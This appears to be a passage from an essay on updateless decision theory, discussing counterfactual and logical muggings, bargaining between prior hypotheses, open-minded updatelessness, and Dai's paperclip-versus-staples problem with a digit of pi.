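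This works less well if the candidates disagree about paying. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that her original prior gave Nomega a probability of 0.1 or 0.5. Under Meacham's method of averaging, she should pay. If we instead treat the two priors as separate bargainers, the first gains $3,455 from paying and the second loses $2,525. The second therefore vetoes the payment, and would do so even if it were very unlikely to be her actual original prior.

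Worse, Nomega itself could be a hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the agent gets $10,000 if she refuses Omega, as an updateful agent does, and nothing if she pays. Geometric UDT would then refuse to pay even if Nomega had a probability of one in a million, whereas an ordinary updateless agent would pay as long as that probability was below about 0.33. Demski's example of a troublesome prior is Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward people with updateful policies. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* asks whether bargaining could justify mostly ignoring such greedy worlds. If the updateful policy is the disagreement point, bargaining does the opposite, because the lizards already have what they want and can veto any change.

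*Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, suggests a different way to draw the line. In its variant of the mugging, Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands one way and offers $100 if it lands the other. The coin has an unknown bias, and Omega first lets the agent watch some practice tosses.

- If Omega predicts what she would do after seeing these same practice tosses, she should use them to estimate the bias. She should pay unless the side on which Omega asks for money has a probability above 10/11.
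- If Omega's chance of rewarding her is the overall probability that she would pay, counting all the practice tosses she might have seen, she should pay whatever she has seen.

The rule is to update on a fact exactly when Omega updates on it in making its prediction. In Nesov's story, Omega imagines the coin landing the other way, so the agent shouldn't update on the coin. Geometric UDT could use this rule by letting hypotheses differ only over facts that predictors hold fixed. Both outcomes of the coin then fall within a single hypothesis, and she pays. The Nomega and Omega cases also share a hypothesis, because Nomega imagines her meeting Omega, so the limit of 0.33 applies again.

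This can't be the whole answer, though, because hypotheses separated like this never affect one another, so they have nothing to bargain over. The nosy puppy and rainbow hypotheses would also have to merge, and the AI would go back to making only rainbows.

### Revising the prior

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) distinguish learning which of several foreseen possibilities is true from becoming aware of a possibility one had never thought of. An open-mindedly updateless agent ignores the first kind of discovery when she evaluates policies. After the second kind, she works out what prior she should have had if she had thought of the possibility from the start, and follows the policy that is best according to that prior.

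Nesov's agent has never thought of Omega's game before Omega appears. An open-minded agent would ask what probability she should have given heads, had she known of the game. The answer is one half, so she pays. This answers the complaint that she never held the beliefs behind the average of $4,950, because an open-minded agent acts on beliefs she should have had. But if someone then tells her about Nomega, she must also choose a prior for Nomega. If she gives Omega and Nomega equal probability because she knows of no reason to favour either, she will refuse to pay.

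The main example in the paper is a game of Chicken in which Alice's opponent predicts her perfectly and moves first. Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. She plans always to dare, expecting him to foresee this and swerve. Then he dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be a "crazy" predictor who dares no matter what. If she now thinks she should have given that possibility a probability above 10%, the best policy is to swerve. A normal predictor can therefore exploit her by daring just to make her think of this possibility. Macé and colleagues find that no rule can always avoid such exploitation and also always choose the policy that is best by the revised prior. They would rather keep the second property, because an agent who refuses to reconsider will crash into every crazy predictor.

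The same thing could happen to someone haggling with Omega. Suppose she plans to pay at most $100, and flexible Omegas accept this because they can see she won't pay more. An Omega then asks for $5,000, and she realises for the first time that some Omegas may have fixed their price there. Let c be the proportion that have. Keeping her limit at $100 is worth 4,950 × (1 − c) dollars on average. Raising it to $5,000 is worth $2,500, because flexible Omegas will then charge her $5,000 too. She should raise it if c is above about 49.5%, so she will if she thinks the two kinds are equally likely. A flexible Omega could take advantage of this without lying, by asking for $5,000 and letting her think of the fixed-price kind herself.

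In the comments under *Open-minded updatelessness*, Kokotajlo argues that the proposal brings back the commitment race, because agents would rush to adopt surprising commitments so that others would revise their priors and give way when they became aware of them. The reply is that if Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start, she would have wanted to swerve anyway, so she is no worse off than if she had been fully aware. Kokotajlo answers that one could say the same of someone who gives in to ordinary threats, since she would have wanted to give in if she had known from the start that she would be threatened.

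## Bargaining over a fact that can be computed

An agent can also change her beliefs by calculating, without hearing anything new. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin in his story with a logical coin, a digit of pi. Omega tells the agent that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and that it is asking her for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided that she would have paid on an even digit.

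For someone who hasn't computed the digit, this is the same gamble as before, and paying is worth $4,950 on average. But she can check Omega's arithmetic, and unlike a coin flip, the 10,000th digit of pi could not have turned out differently. It was never possible for it to be odd. She has to decide whether an impossible outcome should count as much as one that was possible but didn't happen.

### Predicting a choice in an impossible branch

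Omega also has a difficulty, because simply running her program can mislead it about whether she would pay. The next digit, the 10,001st, is 5. If Omega uses that digit, it owes her the prize on the condition that she would have paid on an even one. Suppose her rule is to pay only if the digit is odd. When Omega runs her program, the program computes the digit, finds that it is odd and hands over $100. Omega would then reward her, although it could never collect from her, because it asks for money only on even digits and she refuses to pay on those.

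Nesov's Omega prevents this by altering its copy of her program. Wherever the program works out whether the digit is odd, Omega writes in "false". The altered program keeps its money, so she gets no prize.

A commenter objects that there is no objective answer to what she would do if this digit were even. The result depends on how Omega alters her program, so if she knew Omega's code, she could rewrite her own to get the result she wanted. Omega could instead ask what she would do if she were told that the digit was even, and find out by running her unaltered program on that message. This works for people who believe Omega, but anyone who checks the digit will discover that the message is false.

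The comments under cousin_it's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) suggest comparing proofs. From the false assumption that the digit is even, one can prove both that she pays and that she refuses, and Omega could accept whichever proof is shorter. If her rule is to pay on even digits, the proof that she pays takes a few lines, while the proof that she refuses requires computing the digit and deriving a contradiction. The method fails if the digit has a very short proof, but perhaps a good logical coin should be harder to work out than the agent's rule.

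She may also have a reason to pay if Omega makes its prediction by running an altered copy of her program. If she calculates that the digit is even, either it is even or she is an altered copy and it is odd. She can't tell which, so she should act as if she didn't know the digit. Like the argument that she may be a simulation, this argument depends on how Omega makes its predictions.

### Predicting before anyone can calculate

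Omega can avoid reasoning from false arithmetic by making its prediction early. Suppose that nobody can yet learn anything about a certain digit of pi, but that everyone will later have enough computing power to find it. Omega first estimates the probability p that the agent will later pay $1 if the digit is odd. Once the digit can be computed, Omega gives her $10 with probability p if it is even, and asks her for $1 if it is odd.

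When Omega makes its estimate, it doesn't know the digit either, so "if the digit is odd" is an ordinary supposition. If Omega had already worked out that the digit was even, the probability that she pays given an odd digit would be undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

A logical inductor is one way to get such estimates. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), it assigns prices to mathematical sentences as if they were stocks, while a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems. If a share in "the digit is odd" pays a dollar when the sentence is true, a price of 50 cents amounts to a probability of one half.

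If Omega's estimate matches her actual probability of paying, r, her average gain before the calculation is ½ × 10r − ½ × r = 4.5r dollars. Her best policy is therefore to pay for certain, even though she knows by the time Omega asks that the digit is odd and that she will get nothing in return. Haggling then can't change p, because Omega has already fixed it. If she would pay only x dollars and Omega had set p equal to x, every cent she held back would lower her average gain by 4.5 cents.

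### Paperclips and staples

In these cases, only one side has a decision to make after the calculation. Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) uses a logical coin to set up a bargain between two parties, one that cares only about maximizing paperclips and another that cares only about maximizing staples. Omega creates a universe and gives one of them control of it, depending on the millionth digit of pi.

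| | Digit is odd | Digit is even |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets control | Paperclip maximiser | Staples maximiser |
| What the universe can produce | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |

The digit is odd, and the paperclip maximiser checks this for itself. The staples maximiser then asks it to hand over the universe, because before they knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap.

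They would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit. Each had a one-half chance of getting its favourite product either way, but a swap raised the amount from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰, and so raised the average from 5 × 10⁹ to 5 × 10¹⁹. Now that they know the digit, the paperclip maximiser gets 10¹⁰ paperclips by refusing and none by agreeing.

Before the calculation, the two maximisers could have bargained over the terms. The paperclip maximiser might have promised to hand over an odd universe only with probability r, in return for a promise to hand over an even one for certain. The staples maximiser would gain on average from any r above one in ten billion. Each would prefer to make the smaller promise, but their positions are identical, and the Nash bargaining solution is for both to promise to hand over the universe for certain. After the calculation, the paperclip maximiser won't accept any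 r above zero. Offering to share the universe doesn't help, because whatever the staples maximiser uses for staples can't become paperclips.

Dai sees a problem with either answer. If the paperclip maximiser should honour a deal it would have made without knowing the millionth digit, perhaps it should also honour deals it would have made without knowing the first digit, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If it should keep control, perhaps it should also have refused to swap before it knew the digit, even though swapping was worth much more.

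### The exchange between Nesov and Dai

Nesov at first argued that the paperclip maximiser should keep control. When a coin lands, the heads self and the tails self know different things about it, so they have to set that knowledge aside to reach a joint decision. But everyone who computes a digit of pi gets the same result, so the two maximisers can use it to decide what to do. Then only the odd universe matters, and since the staples maximiser has nothing of value to offer there, the paperclip maximiser should "take the whole pie".

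Dai replied by moving the choice earlier. In this version, Omega explains the game before the paperclip maximiser can compute the digit, and lets it replace itself with an agent that would later hand over an odd universe. It should apparently accept, since accepting turns a one-half chance of 10¹⁰ paperclips into a one-half chance of 10²⁰. Dai asked which decision theory would refuse, and on what grounds. Nesov first responded that an agent that would soon have enough computing power could wait and compute the digit before deciding. But if the paperclip maximiser waits, it will keep an odd universe, and a staples maximiser that reasons the same way will keep an even one.

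Nesov then changed his mind more than once. He returned to his original view because only the party without control could receive the 10²⁰ and an informed winner would have no reason to give it away, but he withdrew this in an edit. He was troubled that learning the digit seemed to lower a player's expected payoff, whatever the digit turned out to be. He wondered whether four parties should decide together: the actual winner and loser, and the impossible pair who would have existed if the digit had been even. They would agree on a policy without using the digit, then use it to work out what the policy required each of them to do. In the end, Nesov said Dai had convinced him that he was confused, and Dai said he was in a similar state. Both saw a resemblance to the agent simulates predictor problem, where knowing more also costs the agent money, but Dai thought the right choice was clearer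 there.

cousin_it applied Dai's argument to the mugging. An AI that can't yet compute the digit has to write a program that will face Omega later, and the AI will keep the proceeds. It only has to choose whether the program pays when asked. This amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that makes any bets on digits of pi should take this one, so it should write a program that pays, even though the program will be able to prove that the digit is even. If an agent should do whatever it would have programmed a successor to do, the AI should also pay when it faces Omega itself.

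The last step is the third premise of the argument from binding, so anyone who rejects that premise can also reject this step. cousin_it found the conclusion startling because it seems to require an agent to keep caring about worlds where 2 + 2 = 5 after calculating that 2 + 2 = 4. But an agent that refuses to do this would want to build successors unlike itself. Demski and colleagues study when agents would not want such successors, and sketch results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

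Another argument for cooperating is based on many digits instead of one. About half of them are odd, so agents who always swap make an average of 5 × 10¹⁹ of their product, and agents who never swap make 5 × 10⁹. Nesov answered that this changes the problem, because the agent would be cooperating with players in other games. An agent that never swaps does keep all of every universe it controls, but it gets nothing from the universes it doesn't control, which are much better suited to its product.

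A commenter under cousin_it's post thinks that the paperclip maximiser should hand over control because of other universes rather than logic. If there are vast numbers of universes, the roles will be reversed in about half of these games, and staples maximisers there will hand over universes to paperclip maximisers if they reason the same way. This gives the staples maximiser something to offer, but only if those universes exist and the paperclip maximiser cares about paperclips in them.

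How Omega picks the digit also matters. In the mugging, an Omega that already knew the digits could ask only about even ones and collect $100 from every payer. Nesov answers that Omega isn't trying to win. If she assigns probability a to Omega having deliberately picked an even digit, and assumes it otherwise picked at random, paying is worth 4,950(1 − a) − 100a dollars, which is positive if a is below 98%. With a less trustworthy predictor, she could insist on choosing the digit herself before hearing the rules.

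### How long to think before committing

An agent that thinks for longer before negotiating can thus lose deals that a less informed one could make. Sometimes it loses them merely because the other side suspects it has done the calculation. Suppose there is a probability c that the paperclip maximiser has secretly computed the digit. If it has, it will agree to a swap only when the digit is even, which is when the staples maximiser would lose by swapping. With Dai's numbers, the staples maximiser should still agree unless 1 − c is below one in ten billion, because it would gain so much from an honest swap. If each universe could produce only three times as much of the other party's product, it should refuse if c is above two thirds.

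In Dai's practical example, two people building an AI together have to settle its goals. They could agree now on how much weight to give each person's goals, or let the AI work out a fair bargain once it knows what it can do. Suppose one wants paperclips and the other staples, the universe is as in Dai's table and can be divided, and neither gets anything without an agreement. An AI that gives paperclips and staples equal weight will make 10²⁰ of whichever is easier, so each person can expect 5 × 10¹⁹. An AI that computes the digit first and then applies the Nash solution will give each person half the universe, so each can expect about 2.5 × 10¹⁹. Agreeing now on equal weights gives each person twice as much on average, but leaves one of them with nothing.

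In the comments under Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky says that an agent doesn't have to stay ignorant to keep such deals. An updateless agent can learn anything, because she responds to what she learns in the way her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says that the earlier self still has to decide which later acts should depend on which information. Any rule for deciding this depends on her prior, and two updateless agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

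Another commenter in that discussion would update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would pay when a physical coin landed tails, but refuse once she had computed an even digit. The commenter accepts losing money in logical muggings, which are probably rare, in exchange for a rule that is meant never to discourage clear thinking. But the rule does discourage clear thinking in a logical mugging, because the agent pays if she takes Omega's word that the digit is even, which is only an observation, and refuses if she checks the digit herself. Before the game, she would therefore prefer not to check. Soto also doubts that one can draw a sharp line between calculation and observation.

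Demski proposed a compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent reasons briefly, then uses the beliefs she has at that point to choose a policy for how to act on the conclusions of much longer reasoning. If she chooses after one second, she pays Omega when the digit takes a minute to compute, but refuses when she can compute it within that second. If she chose even earlier, she would also pay when the digit is easier to compute, but her beliefs would be less sensible. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" and gives no principle for deciding how early to choose. A commenter warns that an AI that reasons too little before choosing might give up control to beings we don't think exist, while one that reasons too much might miss chances to cooperate.

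Some games don't require this compromise. *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) separates cases where being updateless is all upside from cases where it has mixed results, and suggests that the first kind allow more objective guarantees. A symmetric mugging with a digit of pi would be all upside. Payers gain $9,900 whether the digit is odd or even, so they don't need to know what probability they once gave to an odd digit. In Dai's problem, one party always loses by swapping, so the decision depends on those early probabilities. If "odd" and "even" were separate hypotheses in Geometric UDT, a loss under "odd" would rule out the swap for the paperclip maximiser, and a loss under "even" would rule it out for the staples maximiser.

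cousin_it suggests using the knowledge of whoever builds the agent. A programmer who knows the first digit of pi but not the millionth would build an AI that treats the first as settled and honours deals about the millionth. This answers Dai's question about 1 + 1 = 2, but it also preserves the programmer's mistakes. Cole Wyeth makes a similar objection to updatelessness about mathematics in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025): an agent may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about maths. Suppose an agent starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that 7 × 8 is 54. A predictor asks for $100 if it isn't, and promises $10,000 if it is to anyone who would pay. By her first beliefs, paying is worth 0.1 × 10,000 − 0.9 × 100 = $910, so she will keep paying after she has learned her times tables.

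Wyeth instead proposes an agent that starts with evidential decision theory and makes commitments using everything it knows at the time. It would agree to Dai's swap if it considered it before computing the digit, and refuse if it considered it afterwards. Wyeth admits that such an agent might begin rewriting itself as soon as it was switched on, when it knew almost nothing, which would bring back the original problem.

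The open-minded updatelessness of Macé and colleagues is a compromise, but the definition that Demski revised in May 2026 leaves open whether a calculation should change the agent's probabilities. A commenter on *In defense of open minded UDT* (2024) considers an Omega that offers the same deal about a digit every day. Perhaps the agent should stop paying on the day she would have learned the digit if Omega had never appeared. Someone who computes digits of pi for a living might stop within a week, but most people would never have looked up the 10,000th digit, so under this rule they would keep paying for the rest of their lives.
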